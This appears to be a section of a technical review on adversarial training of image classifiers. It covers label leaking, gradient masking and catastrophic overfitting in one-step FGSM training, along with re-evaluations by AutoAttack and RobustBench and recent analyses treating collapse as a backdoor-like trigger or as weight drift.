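Wang and Zhang first measured the loss gradient on CIFAR-10 test images. Its squared length averaged 395 for an ordinary network and 3.8 for a PGD-trained one. They hypothesised that small gradients make a network robust, because an attacker who follows a tiny gradient will probably fail however many steps they take. But gradient masking also makes attacks fail, so a method that shrinks the gradient may weaken the attacks used to test the network without making it more robust.

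For each training image, the method works as follows:

1. Find the most confusing class, which is the wrong class to which the network gives the highest probability.
2. Move every pixel by a random amount between −ε and +ε.
3. Take one step of size ε that lowers the loss on the most confusing class, then clip any pixel that is now more than ε from its original value.
4. Take some of the training label away from the true class and divide it among the wrong classes.
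5. Update the weights using the attacked image and the altered label.

The random start does not hide the signs of the step. With ε = 8, a pixel first shifted by −5 and then by +8 ends at +3, while one first shifted by +5 ends at +13, which clipping reduces to +8. The final change never has the opposite sign to the step, so if the attacker computes the step from the true label, the perturbation still contains some information about that label. The random start probably helps because the attacker computes the gradient at an unpredictable point, so the network cannot lower its loss just by having a misleading gradient at the clean image.

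Targeting the most confusing class gives a stronger attack than targeting the least likely one, because a small perturbation can rarely make a network classify a picture as something very different. A network trained on random-start FGSM had 55.8% accuracy under FGSM, 55.4% under the most-confusing-class attack and 75.5% under the least-likely-class attack.

This attack still uses the true label, because the attacker needs it to know which classes are wrong. If the network classifies the image correctly, the target is the runner-up class. Otherwise, the target is the wrong class that the network already predicts, and the perturbation pushes the image further towards that class. With only two classes, the target is always the wrong class, so the step is identical to a true-label FGSM step.

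The next table shows results for networks that Wang and Zhang trained without altering the labels. The last column is accuracy under a seven-step attack with a random start, and every attack uses ε = 8.

| One-step attack in training | Clean | FGSM | Seven steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM, random start | 89.8% | 55.8% | 48.0% |
| Least likely class, random start | 91.4% | 46.6% | 36.0% |
| Most confusing class | 86.4% | 70.7% | 40.3% |
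| Most confusing class, random start | 89.9% | 62.6% | 48.4% |

The random start raised the accuracy of true-label FGSM training under the seven-step attack from 0.0% to 48.0%, and replacing the true label with the most confusing class then added only 0.4 points. This counts against the idea that the label in the perturbation was the main problem with one-step training.

The altered label gives each wrong class k a share proportional to v_k − v_MC + 0.01, where v_k = −log p_k and v_MC is the value for the most confusing class. The true class keeps nine times as much as the wrong class with the largest share. Take four classes, of which A is correct:

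| | A | B | C | D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network's probability | 70% | 20% | 8% | 2% |
| Altered training label | 86.5% | 0.04% | 3.8% | 9.6% |

Most of the removed probability goes to the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, which raises the loss. If the network assigns equal probability to all nine wrong classes of CIFAR-10, the label gives the true class 50% and each of the others 5.6%. In that case, the method is the same as ordinary label smoothing, a common way to discourage overconfidence.

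Altering the labels raised accuracy under a 20-step attack from 43.4% to 55.3%, and longer training raised it to 57.8%, with 91.2% clean accuracy. Wang and Zhang's own PGD-trained network reached 47.6% under the attack and 88.0% on clean images. Their best network, trained at ε = 4 but attacked at ε = 8, scored 92.9% on clean images and 66.9% under the 20-step attack. It is odd that training on smaller perturbations protected better against larger ones, and in hindsight this was a reason to doubt the test.

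They also reported a limit to the remedy. With ε at 12 or 16, one-step training brought label leaking and gradient masking back on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs. Both problems were severe on ImageNet at ε = 16, so they used two steps of 8 there instead.

### Feature scattering

In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training*, Zhang and Wang (2019) argue that attacking towards a wrong class cannot fully remove label leaking. They therefore dropped the classification loss from the attack. Instead, they perturb a whole batch of images to move the network's features, in this case the logits, as far as possible from their original values.

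The method starts each perturbed image at a random point within ε of the clean one and passes both batches through the network. It then computes a cost for every pairing of clean image i with perturbed image j:

c_ij = 1 − cosine similarity of their features.

Next it matches the clean batch to the perturbed batch by solving an optimal transport problem, in which each clean image may divide its weight among several perturbed ones. The distance D between the batches is the total transport cost of the best matching. The method then takes one step of size ε along the sign of D's gradient to increase that distance. The true labels, smoothed by 0.5, are used only in the final stage, when the network trains on the perturbed images.

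Suppose a batch has two images. Matching each clean image to its own perturbed version has transport costs of 0.1 and 0.2, while the crossed pairings have costs of 0.6 and 0.7. Each image has half the weight, so D = (0.1 + 0.2)/2 = 0.15. Now suppose the perturbation swaps the two images' features exactly. The crossed pairings then have zero cost, and D falls to zero. If the images belong to different classes, the swap would be a complete success for an ordinary attack, but it scores zero under feature scattering because D measures how far the batch as a whole has moved, not how badly the network misclassifies it.

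Zhang and Wang compared their network with networks trained by bilateral adversarial training and by PGD training on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. The last column uses a margin loss, the difference between the largest incorrect logit and the correct one.

| Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Margin loss, 100 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD | 85.7% | 54.9% | 44.9% | 44.8% | 45.4% |
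| Bilateral | 91.2% | 70.7% | 57.5% | 55.2% | 53.8% |
| Feature scattering | 90.0% | 78.4% | 70.5% | 68.6% | 60.6% |

They also trained an otherwise identical network on perturbations made from the true label. It scored 50.3% in the last column, and they concluded that feature scattering was the main source of the improvement. To check for a degenerate minimum, they tested their defended model on perturbations transferred from other networks. Accuracy stayed between 79.8% and 89.0%, well above the white-box scores, so they concluded that the solution was not degenerate.

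### Re-testing with AutoAttack

In 2020, Croce and Hein, in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, re-tested both defences along with dozens of others. They thought many evaluations went wrong because researchers had to tune each attack by hand. Their answer, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings:

- An iterative attack on the ordinary loss, which adjusts its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and restarts from the best point so far.
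- The same attack with a different loss, aimed in turn at each of the nine wrong classes with the highest scores.
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class.
- Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores but no gradients.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. The result is an upper limit on true robustness, since a better attack might still succeed.

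The new loss deals with a weakness of the ordinary one. If a network's logits are very large, its probability for the correct class rounds to exactly 1, the gradient rounds to 0, and the attacker has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio divides this problem out:

DLR = −(z_y − largest other logit) / (largest logit − third largest logit).

For logits of 5, 3 and 1 with the first class correct, this is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves the network's decisions and this value unchanged, but makes the ordinary gradient vanish.

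AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one of 49 networks without random components, and the gap was over 10 points for 13 networks. Croce and Hein tested two networks from the bilateral project, which they identify as R-MOSA-LA-4 and R-MC-LA-4. The 66.9% reported for R-MC-LA-4 matches the 20-step score of the network trained at ε = 4.

| Network | Clean | Reported | Ordinary loss only | Square Attack only | AutoAttack |
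| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PGD training (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14% | 47.04% | 44.75% | 53.10% | 44.04% |
| Feature scattering | 89.98% | 60.6% | 64.42% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Bilateral, R-MOSA-LA-4 | 92.80% | 58.6% | 59.09% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Bilateral, R-MC-LA-4 | 92.82% | 66.9% | 69.62% | 66.77% | 26.93% |

The reported figures were too high by 24 points for feature scattering and by 29 and 40 for the bilateral networks. The 40-point gap is a little unfair to Wang and Zhang, who had also published a figure of 60.3% for the same kind of network under a 200-step attack on the margin loss, which was too high by 33 points.

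Both defences proved less robust than PGD training, which they had seemed to beat by a wide margin. They kept more clean accuracy, though, and their accuracy under attack did not fall to zero like that of the FGSM-trained networks of 2017. Croce and Hein's list also includes a smaller network that Wong, Rice and Kolter trained with FGSM on true labels, using one step per batch from a random start. It scored 43.21%, higher than all three networks from Wang and Zhang's projects.

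Rounding probably does not explain why the ordinary loss fails here, because both methods train on softened labels that discourage extreme confidence. The softened labels may be part of the cause. When a network spreads its remaining probability evenly over nine wrong classes, the gradient of the ordinary loss pulls the image towards all nine at once, although the attacker only needs to reach one. Croce and Hein do not test this idea, but aiming at one class at a time did strengthen the attack. Against feature scattering, the DLR attack left 48.96% accuracy without a target class and 37.29% with targets. Against the PGD-trained network, adding targets lowered accuracy by less than two points.

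### What a label-free perturbation guarantees

If the batch is random, feature scattering guarantees that an attacked test image contains no more information about its label than the clean image did. This follows from the information argument, because the perturbation depends only on the image, the other images in the batch, random numbers and the network's weights, and the last three add no information about that image's label.

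The guarantee is weaker for training images, because the weights have already adapted to their labels. If the network has partly memorised those labels, its features, and therefore the perturbations, may reflect them. This route is much less direct than computing the gradient from the label, and nobody has shown that it mattered for feature scattering.

More importantly, the guarantee covers only what the perturbation contains, not whether the training attack comes close to the worst perturbation or whether the network's gradient is a reliable guide for the evaluator. The 24-point gap shows that the evaluators' gradients were misleading even though the training perturbations used no labels. Gradient size is also not the reliable measure of safety that Wang and Zhang first hoped it would be. In their appendix, the bilateral network's average squared gradient is less than half that of the PGD-trained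 network, and they acknowledge that gradient size cannot rank two adversarially trained networks.

The comparison with the network trained on true labels has the same problem. That network's 50.3% and feature scattering's 60.6% both came from the 100-step attack that overstated feature scattering's robustness by 24 points. The two figures therefore don't show whether removing the label improved robustness or only made the network harder to attack with that attack's loss.

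### The warning signs, applied to 2016

By the time feature scattering appeared, researchers had two published lists of things to check. Athalye and colleagues named five signs that a network's gradients are misleading the attacker:

- one-step attacks do better than iterative ones;
- black-box attacks do better than white-box ones;
- attacks with no limit on the perturbation still fail on some images;
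- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger ε does not make the attack more successful.

Carlini and colleagues turned most of these into tests that an evaluator should run, and warned against relying on FGSM alone or testing a network only with the attack used to train it. The main results of 2016 came from testing each network only with its own training attack.

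Accuracy above the clean level belongs with the five signs, though it is not one of them. The table shows four checks on the two kinds of ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues trained. The black-box figures come from a test by Tramèr and colleagues a year later.

| Check | FGSM-trained network | Least-likely-class network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attacked accuracy above clean accuracy? | Yes: 88.7% against 76.6% | No: 73.9% against 77.6% |
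| Accuracy rises with ε? | Yes: 86.2% at ε = 2, 88.7% at ε = 8 | Slightly: 73.5% at ε = 2, 74.5% at ε = 8 |
| One-step attack beats iterative attack? | No published result | No: 73.9% against 1.5% |
| Black-box attack beats white-box attack? | No published result | Yes: about 64% against 73.4% |

The third check differs from the others because Athalye and colleagues' sign appears when an iterative attack gets stuck. On the least-likely-class network, the iterative attack succeeded on nearly every photograph, so the sign is absent even though the one-step score was false. An evaluator who ran the check would still have found the problem by seeing the 1.5% score.

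The remaining two checks are harder to apply in retrospect. Kurakin and colleagues stopped at ε = 16, below the size at which any classifier should fail. With ε = 128, an attacker could turn every photograph into the same flat grey, and no classifier could do better than guessing. If an FGSM-trained network had still scored 80% at that size, the result would have shown that its apparent robustness was false. Random sampling might have found little, since images that gradient attacks can find are often very rare among random perturbations.

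Passing the checks is weaker evidence than failing them. The published scores for feature scattering and bilateral adversarial training look normal. Accuracy is highest on clean images, lower under FGSM, and lower still under iterative attacks, and transferred perturbations do less damage than white-box ones. One warning sign appeared when Croce and Hein used a stronger black-box attack. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, lowered feature scattering's accuracy to 59.12%, while the iterative attack on the ordinary loss left it at 64.42%. Square Attack also lowered accuracy more than the iterative attack on R-MC-LA-4, but not on the PGD-trained network.

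Athalye and colleagues had warned that their five signs of gradient obfuscation might not cover every case, and Carlini and colleagues called their own list neither necessary nor sufficient. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, describe a trend of treating the five signs as a sufficient test anyway, particularly for defences that inject random noise into the network. They argue that the signs are not conclusive.

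### Counting only images that were right before the attack

Evaluators also measure robustness differently. Some count every attacked image that the network classifies correctly, while others also require the network to classify the clean version correctly. Carlini and colleagues note that papers vary on whether an adversarial example must start from a correctly classified image.

Take ten images and a network that has learned to exploit FGSM perturbations. It gets seven of the ten right when they are clean.

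| Images | Clean | FGSM, true label | Iterative attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 6 | right | right | wrong |
| 7 | right | wrong | wrong |
| 8 to 10 | wrong | right | wrong |
| Score, counting every image | 70% | 90% | 0% |
| Score, counting only images right when clean | 70% | 60% | 0% |

Counting every image gives 90%, which is impossible for a working attack and would make a careful reader suspicious. The stricter count leaves out images 8 to 10, which were the evidence of a problem, and gives 60%, an ordinary result for a defended network. Both counts are for the same network, which the iterative attack fools every time.

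The stricter count is correct by definition, because the allowed perturbations include making no change. But it always keeps adversarial accuracy at or below clean accuracy, regardless of the state of the gradients, so a score below the clean level is no longer evidence that the attack worked. Evaluators who want to see whether adversarial accuracy exceeds clean accuracy, the symptom of label leaking, also need to report the plain count.

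The predicted-label remedy has the same weakness, since it too would remove the symptom and leave the false robustness on images 1 to 6.

### What RobustBench requires

RobustBench (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public leaderboard, made these practices standard. It uses the stricter count of robust accuracy, the share of images that the network classifies correctly under all allowed perturbations. Its maintainers fix ε at the usual value for each dataset and run AutoAttack themselves instead of accepting the designers' numbers. If another attack gives a lower accuracy, the leaderboard shows that too.

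A network must meet three conditions to enter. Its gradients with respect to the image must generally be non-zero, its output must not be random, and it must not run an optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make standard attacks fail without being much more robust, and no standard test evaluates them reliably. Designers must also publish a paper and share the trained network. An entry without the network can be listed temporarily, marked as unverified.

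The leaderboard checks for one of the warning signs automatically through AutoAttack, which prints a warning if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond what the gradient-based attacks achieved. Croce and colleagues added this check after a network scored 18.50% under AutoAttack, although its designers had reported 52.4% robust accuracy. Square Attack accounted for more than 10 points of the drop. Running it from 30 random starts instead of one lowered the network's accuracy to 7.40%.

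A network like the FGSM-trained ones of 2016 and 2017 could not rank high on the benchmark, because AutoAttack includes iterative attacks. It would score about the same as an undefended network, even though the benchmark does not test for label leaking.

In July 2026 Bunzel still described RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness, with AutoAttack as its test. Bunzel criticised it for listing only robust models, which leaves out how much clean accuracy they lost. The third entry condition leaves a larger gap, because it excludes most defences that adapt to each image at test time, which usually run an optimisation loop. Their designers have to choose their own attack, label and way of counting.

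## 2020 to 2026: tests of whether networks read the label in the perturbation

One-step training had a poor reputation by 2020 because networks trained on FGSM failed under iterative attacks. In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) showed that a small change could make it work. They added a random amount between −ε and +ε to every pixel, as Wang and Zhang had in 2018, and then took one clipped step of size α using the true label.

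On CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, the method took 12 minutes to train a network that kept 44% to 46% accuracy under PGD with 50 steps and ten restarts. PGD training took 69 minutes and reached 50.7%. Without the random start, the same method ended at 0%. Wong and colleagues found that accuracy under PGD suddenly falls to zero in such runs, which they named catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy under FGSM jumps at the same time. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* reports both changes around epoch 13.

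| Start | Step size α | Average change along the step | Clean | PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 8 | 8 | 85.18% | 0.00% |
| Random | 8 | 6 | 85.32% | 44.01% |
| Random | 10 | 6.9 | 83.81% | 46.06% |
| Random | 16 | 8 | 86.05% | 0.00% |

The third column follows from the recipe. With α = 8, only pixels that start in the direction of the step reach the limit, and the average perturbation size over all starting points is 6. With α = 16, every pixel reaches the limit wherever it started. The network then trains on perturbations with every pixel at the limit, as under plain FGSM, and it collapses even though the attack computes the gradient at a random point.

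Wong and colleagues concluded that training images need to cover the whole permitted range, including changes smaller than ε. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) disputes this. A version of PGD training modified to test the idea reached 50.64% accuracy, no worse than the 50.48% of ordinary PGD training, so covering the whole range did not seem to matter. The paper argues that a random start helps because it shortens the perturbation, which makes FGSM's linear approximation more accurate.

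A third explanation is that the label is harder to extract when the average change is 6 than when it is 8, because the sign pattern in the perturbation is weaker. All three explanations fit the table. But the two stable runs also used the true label, and at least three quarters of the pattern's strength remained after the random start, so a trace of the label in the perturbation is not enough to cause a collapse.

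The random start failed to prevent collapse at larger ε in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, and in *Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) it only delayed the collapse from about epoch 20 to epoch 70.

### Attacking with a random label

If a collapsed network classifies an FGSM image correctly, the perturbation may have helped or it may have done nothing. These are hard to tell apart when the attack uses the true label, because the network often recognises the picture anyway. In *Investigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2023) separated the two by drawing a random class for each image, running FGSM with that class in place of the true label, and counting how often the network output the random class.

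With ten classes, a perturbation that has no effect gives a random-label accuracy of 10%, because the network's prediction matches a random class one time in ten. A working attack pushes the prediction away from the class the attack was given, so accuracy should fall below 10%. Accuracy above 10% means the perturbation moves the prediction towards that class, since the image contains no information about a class drawn at random. Lu's MNIST experiment lacked this control.

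He and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with true-label FGSM and no random start, and turned off weight decay to make the collapse happen reliably. It came at epoch 23 for ε = 8 and at epoch 10 for ε = 16. Random-label accuracy then peaked at about 40% for ε = 8 and above 90% for ε = 16. These figures are for training images, and test images gave similar results. A larger network, WideResNet-28-10, collapsed earlier and its random-label accuracy also rose quickly.

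The scores include the one image in ten for which the random class is the true one. If the network gets nearly all of those right, they contribute about 10 points, which means it output the wrong class it was given for about a third of the remaining images at ε = 8 and roughly nine in ten at ε = 16.

Only the label used in the attack changed, so that label must influence the network's answer. This rules out one common view of collapse, in which the perturbation becomes meaningless and the network treats attacked images like clean ones.

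At ε = 8, the collapsed network scored 99.3% on true-label FGSM images but only about 40% on random-label ones, probably because it uses both the perturbation and the picture. With the true label, both point to the same class, so even a weak signal in the perturbation can settle doubtful cases. With a random label they usually disagree, and the network often follows the picture. Clean accuracy was 75.9%, so the true-label perturbations corrected at least 23.4 of the 24.1 points of clean error, or 97%. For the 2016 ImageNet network, the corresponding minimum was just over half of the clean error.

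He and colleagues also ran FGSM on one test image ten times, once for each class, while gradually increasing the step size. At small steps, the network's probability for the class used in the attack went down, as it should. Near the full ε it went up, for the wrong classes as well as the right one. The gradient-reversal account predicts this pattern, in which the loss rises and then falls along the step.

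The two accounts are hard to separate with this test. The sine-shaped score described earlier would have a random-label accuracy of 100%, since its answer under FGSM always matches the label used. High random-label accuracy therefore shows that the network's output follows the label used in the attack, but not that the network has a separate detector for sign patterns or that it needed true labels in training to acquire one. He and colleagues ran the test only on networks trained with true-label FGSM.

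They call the behaviour self-fitting and suggest that it may be a primary cause of the collapse. The timing counts against this, because accuracy under PGD falls abruptly, while random-label accuracy rises gradually as training continues afterwards. At ε = 8 the network had only 0.1% accuracy under PGD, yet its output followed a wrong label only about a third of the time. The network could equally be learning to read labels after the one-step attack has stopped working.

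### Removing one channel

The first layer of a ResNet-18 applies 64 small filters to the image, and each filter's responses form a channel. He and colleagues measured how much each channel's responses varied across FGSM training images. After the collapse, a few channels varied far more than before, and many others barely responded. They set the most variable channel to zero and tested the network again at ε = 8.

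| Network | Clean, intact | Clean, one channel removed | FGSM, intact | FGSM, one channel removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-18, not collapsed | 75.2% | about 75% | 50.0% | 47.4% |
| ResNet-18, collapsed | 75.9% | about 76% | 99.3% | 13.0% |
| WideResNet-28-10, not collapsed | 76.4% | 56.5% | 51.2% | 31.7% |
| WideResNet-28-10, collapsed | 79.2% | 68.8% | 99.5% | 7.1% |

In the collapsed ResNet-18, removing one of 64 channels lowered FGSM accuracy by 86 points and barely changed clean accuracy. (He and colleagues report the change in clean accuracy as a rise of 0.4 points in their text and a fall of 0.4 in their table.) The WideResNet result is less clear because its first layer has only 16 channels, so removing one hurts even a healthy network. But clean and FGSM accuracy fell by about the same amount in the healthy WideResNet, while FGSM accuracy fell nine times as far as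 clean accuracy in the collapsed one.

The experiment shows that the collapsed network depends on this channel for its high FGSM score, but the reason is less clear. If He and colleagues recomputed the attack on the pruned network, its gradient may have become a better guide for the attack, so that FGSM worked again. If they reused the old perturbations, the pruned network could no longer benefit from them. Either explanation fits their remark that the perturbation becomes adversarial again.

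Such a channel probably amplifies fine detail. He and colleagues note that the most variable channels also have the most variable weights, which suggests that they respond to sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. In a smaller network, *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* had found a Laplace filter that grew during the collapse. Such a filter multiplies a pixel by four and subtracts its four neighbours. On a patch where every value is 100, it returns 0. If a perturbation adds 8 to the centre and subtracts 8 from each neighbour, it returns 4 × 108 − 4 × 92 = 64. The filter cancels the smooth part of the picture and enlarges the sign pattern, so later layers receive a much clearer copy of the perturbation.

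Removing the channel did not restore robustness. PGD accuracy stayed near zero until He and colleagues resumed training, then recovered quickly and later collapsed again. The channel therefore helps produce the misleadingly high FGSM accuracy, but other parts of the network leave the network vulnerable to iterative attacks. *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting* (2024) traced the collapse to "pseudo-robust shortcuts" in the early layers, which can stop one-step attacks on their own, and found that eliminating them partly restored robustness.

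### Wrong answers that the attack corrects

Gui, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fast Adversarial Training Paradigm*, followed individual training images through a run. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, using FGSM with a random start, and sorted the images at each epoch into five groups:

1. right when clean, wrong when attacked;
2. right both times;
3. wrong both times, with the same wrong class;
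4. wrong when clean, right when attacked;
5. wrong both times, with different wrong classes.

Around epoch 91 the network collapsed. The first group shrank because FGSM now rarely fooled the network, and the fourth grew to include most of the clean images that the network misclassified. Gui and colleagues call this label flipping.

Most of the misclassified images moved to the true class, which means that the perturbation pushed them toward it. A perturbation that had only become harmless would have left them in the third group, and one that changed the wrong answers at random would have moved about one in nine to the true class.

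*Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (Lin, Yu and Liu, 2023) had described a broader version of this. On networks trained with one-step attacks, some attacked images had a lower loss than the clean originals. These included images that the network already classified correctly and became more confident about, as well as images whose predicted class changed.

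When Gui and colleagues attacked only the training images that the network currently misclassified, training became unstable and accuracy under iterative attack was low. When they attacked only the correctly classified ones, training was stable, but the network ended up less robust than with standard training. These results fit the idea that networks read the label in the perturbation, since a hint about the class helps most where the network would otherwise be wrong. They also fit a simpler explanation, that pushing an already misclassified image further from its class does little to teach the network where its boundaries should be.

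They blame an imbalance between the two halves of adversarial training, in which lowering the loss outweighs the search for harmful perturbations. This resembles the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues described in 2017. The imbalance explains why attacked images stop being harmful, and the fourth group shows that they then become helpful.

### The perturbation as a weak backdoor trigger

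In a backdoor attack, someone adds a small pattern, the trigger, to some training images so that the trained network assigns any image containing it to a chosen target class but otherwise behaves normally. In *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that a collapsed network has learned something similar, with FGSM perturbations as the trigger and the true class as the target.

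Zhao and colleagues consider availability attacks the closest parallel to this collapse. Those attacks can leave a network with about 10% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10, whereas a collapsed network keeps much of its clean accuracy, so the researchers call its trigger weak.

They tested the idea by trying to stop the trigger from forming. During training they kept a running average of the sign patterns for each class and added a penalty for patterns close to their class average. The sign function is flat almost everywhere, so the formula as printed would give the weights no gradient; the code presumably uses a smoother substitute. The table gives results for a ResNet-18 at the end of training, at ε = 16. "Noise only" means images with the random start but no gradient step.

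| Dataset | Training | Clean | Noise only | FGSM | PGD, 10 steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM, random start | 80.80% | 83.16% | 76.62% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-10 | The same, with penalty | 73.34% | 73.05% | 44.15% | 33.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | FGSM, random start | 39.40% | 52.36% | 47.41% | 0.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | The same, with penalty | 48.70% | 48.71% | 22.58% | 16.57% |

The penalty prevented the collapse on both datasets, and Zhao and colleagues take this as confirmation that class-wide triggers exist. The result is weak evidence for that cause, because an unrelated penalty in the same paper also prevented the collapse, keeping accuracy under ten-step PGD at 36.2% on CIFAR-10. That penalty discourages unusually large weights and does not involve classes or perturbations.

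The collapsed CIFAR-100 network scored 8 points higher under FGSM than on clean images, the familiar symptom of label leaking. But it scored another 5 points higher on images with only random noise added, and that noise contains no information about the label. The network had trained only on noisy images and seems to have become poor at classifying clean ones, so the noise-only score is the fairer baseline. Because FGSM lowered accuracy from that baseline, the 47.41% is not evidence that this network reads labels from the perturbation. On CIFAR-10, the FGSM score was below clean accuracy even though the network had collapsed completely.

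Another result seems to contradict the idea that the perturbation encodes the label, since one would expect such perturbations to differ between classes. Zhao and colleagues compared the sign patterns of different classes on CIFAR-10 using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much work it takes to turn one collection of points into another. At epoch 5, before the collapse, the classes were clearly separated. At epoch 20, after it, the distance was 0 and the classes overlapped in a two-dimensional plot.

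The contradiction goes away if the code depends on the image. For two classes, FGSM subtracts the image's sign pattern s(x) if the label is +1 and adds it if the label is −1. Suppose each image has two pixels, and in each class half of the images have the pattern (+, −) and half have (−, +).

| Pattern s(x) | Signs if the label is +1 | Signs if the label is −1 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (+, −) | (−, +) | (+, −) |
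| (−, +) | (+, −) | (−, +) |

Both classes produce (+, −) and (−, +) equally often, so the distance between their perturbation distributions is 0 and nobody could infer the label from the perturbation alone. But anyone who also knows the image's pattern can always infer it. The network may be able to do so too, because it receives the image and the perturbation together and its own weights determine the pattern.

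The overlap is therefore evidence against a fixed pattern for each class, which the word "trigger" suggests, but not against label reading. It also shows that separable perturbations do not cause a network to collapse. Zhang and colleagues had found in 2022 that perturbations are easy to sort by class in networks close to their random starting weights, and here too they were easiest to sort while the network was still robust.

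For a related training method that reuses perturbations from earlier epochs, Zhao and colleagues describe the class-wide part as a marginal contribution to perturbations that mostly do not differ between classes, and they do not claim that the trigger is large. They also found that perturbations for images of the same class were less alike under FGSM training than under PGD training, although the network's predictions on them were more uniform. The lower similarity fits poorly with a fixed trigger.

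There is better evidence that some of the signal is shared between images. *Mitigating Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training via Label Information Elimination*, a 2025 conference paper, reports that after the collapse, label information from certain images transfers to others, making the network much more likely to assign the modified images to the intended class. A code that depended entirely on the individual image would not transfer. The paper reports this only for certain images, which suggests that the signal is partly shared and partly specific to each image.

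### Collapse as a drift of the weights

Chao Pan, who co-wrote that 2025 paper, has since offered an explanation that does not involve labels. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), Pan trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with plain FGSM at ε = 8 and saved its weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80% and accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%.

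Pan also saved a running average of the weights, which stayed robust throughout, and measured training loss and robustness along the straight line from the average to the current weights. The loss varied by at most 7.5% along these lines, but after the collapse, moving from the average to the current weights removed 69% to 77% of the robustness. Minimizing the loss therefore does little to move the weights back. This is the degenerate minimum again, now measured within one run. Robust and fragile weights lie close together and have nearly the same one-step loss.

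Pan describes the training attack after the collapse as a no-op, so that the network in effect trains on clean data. The random-label test contradicts this. If the attack had no effect, random-label accuracy would be 10% and accuracy under FGSM would equal clean accuracy, but He and colleagues measured a random-label accuracy of about 40% and a gap of 23 points between FGSM and clean accuracy. Pan's own run also suggests that the attack had an effect. Accuracy under a three-step PGD attack rose to 86%, apparently above the clean accuracy at that stage. Pan correctly treats this as gradient masking, but masking alone does not raise accuracy above the clean level.

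The rest of Pan's account is compatible with label reading because it describes where the weights move, not what the perturbation contains. In Pan's run, the cosine similarity between the one-step direction and a PGD direction fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches, and robustness collapsed only after that. He et al. saved their network only once per epoch and saw random-label accuracy keep rising after the collapse. Together, the two runs suggest that the one-step direction first diverges from the PGD direction, then robustness collapses, and then the network increasingly exploits the label. This order is tentative because the training recipes differed. Measuring random-label accuracy every 100 batches would test it.

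Pan found that images lost their robustness at different times. About 16% of the initially robust images failed at least 100 batches before the median image, and the early failures tended to be images that the healthy network had classified by a narrow margin. A second run gave a similar order, with a rank correlation of 0.48, so the images themselves have some influence on the collapse.

Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022), in *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, tested the influence of the images more directly by changing the dataset. They modified ordinary photographs in controlled ways and could cause collapse by adding features that help to tell the classes apart but are too fragile to give robustness on their own. This is stronger evidence about cause than the other tests offer, because the change came before the collapse. It suggests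 that reading the label in the perturbation is one of several routes to collapse, since here a property of the training images determined whether the network collapsed.

### Three failures that overlap

Papers on one-step training often use label leaking, gradient masking and catastrophic overfitting almost interchangeably. They have different definitions, and different measurements reveal them.

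| | Label leaking | Gradient masking | Catastrophic overfitting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Definition | An attacked image is classified correctly if the attack used the true label, but wrongly if it did not | Gradients mislead the attacker, so gradient attacks fail although adversarial examples exist nearby | Accuracy under iterative attack collapses during one-step training, while accuracy under the one-step attack rises |
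| Test | Compare a true-label attack with an equally strong label-free one, or measure random-label accuracy | Compare one-step with iterative attacks, and white-box with black-box ones | Track accuracy under both kinds of attack during training |
| Possible without label leaking? | | Yes | Probably |
| Possible without gradient masking? | No | | No |
| Possible without catastrophic overfitting? | Yes | Yes | |

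Label leaking implies at least some masking. When a label-free attack fools the network and the true-label attack does not, the true-label attack has missed an adversarial example within ε. Leaking can occur without a collapse, since the sine-shaped score leaks half its labels without any training. But among trained networks, the clearest cases of label reading come from collapsed ones.

Masking is the most general of the three, and feature scattering is an example of it without a collapse or label-based training perturbations.

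Catastrophic overfitting always involves masking, because the one-step attack fails while an iterative attack finds adversarial examples. Catastrophic overfitting also occurs with attacks other than FGSM. *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* produced it with a one-step version of DeepFool, which moves an input toward the nearest boundary between classes. He and colleagues produced it with multi-step training at ε = 16. Once each step was 12 or larger, adding steps did not help.

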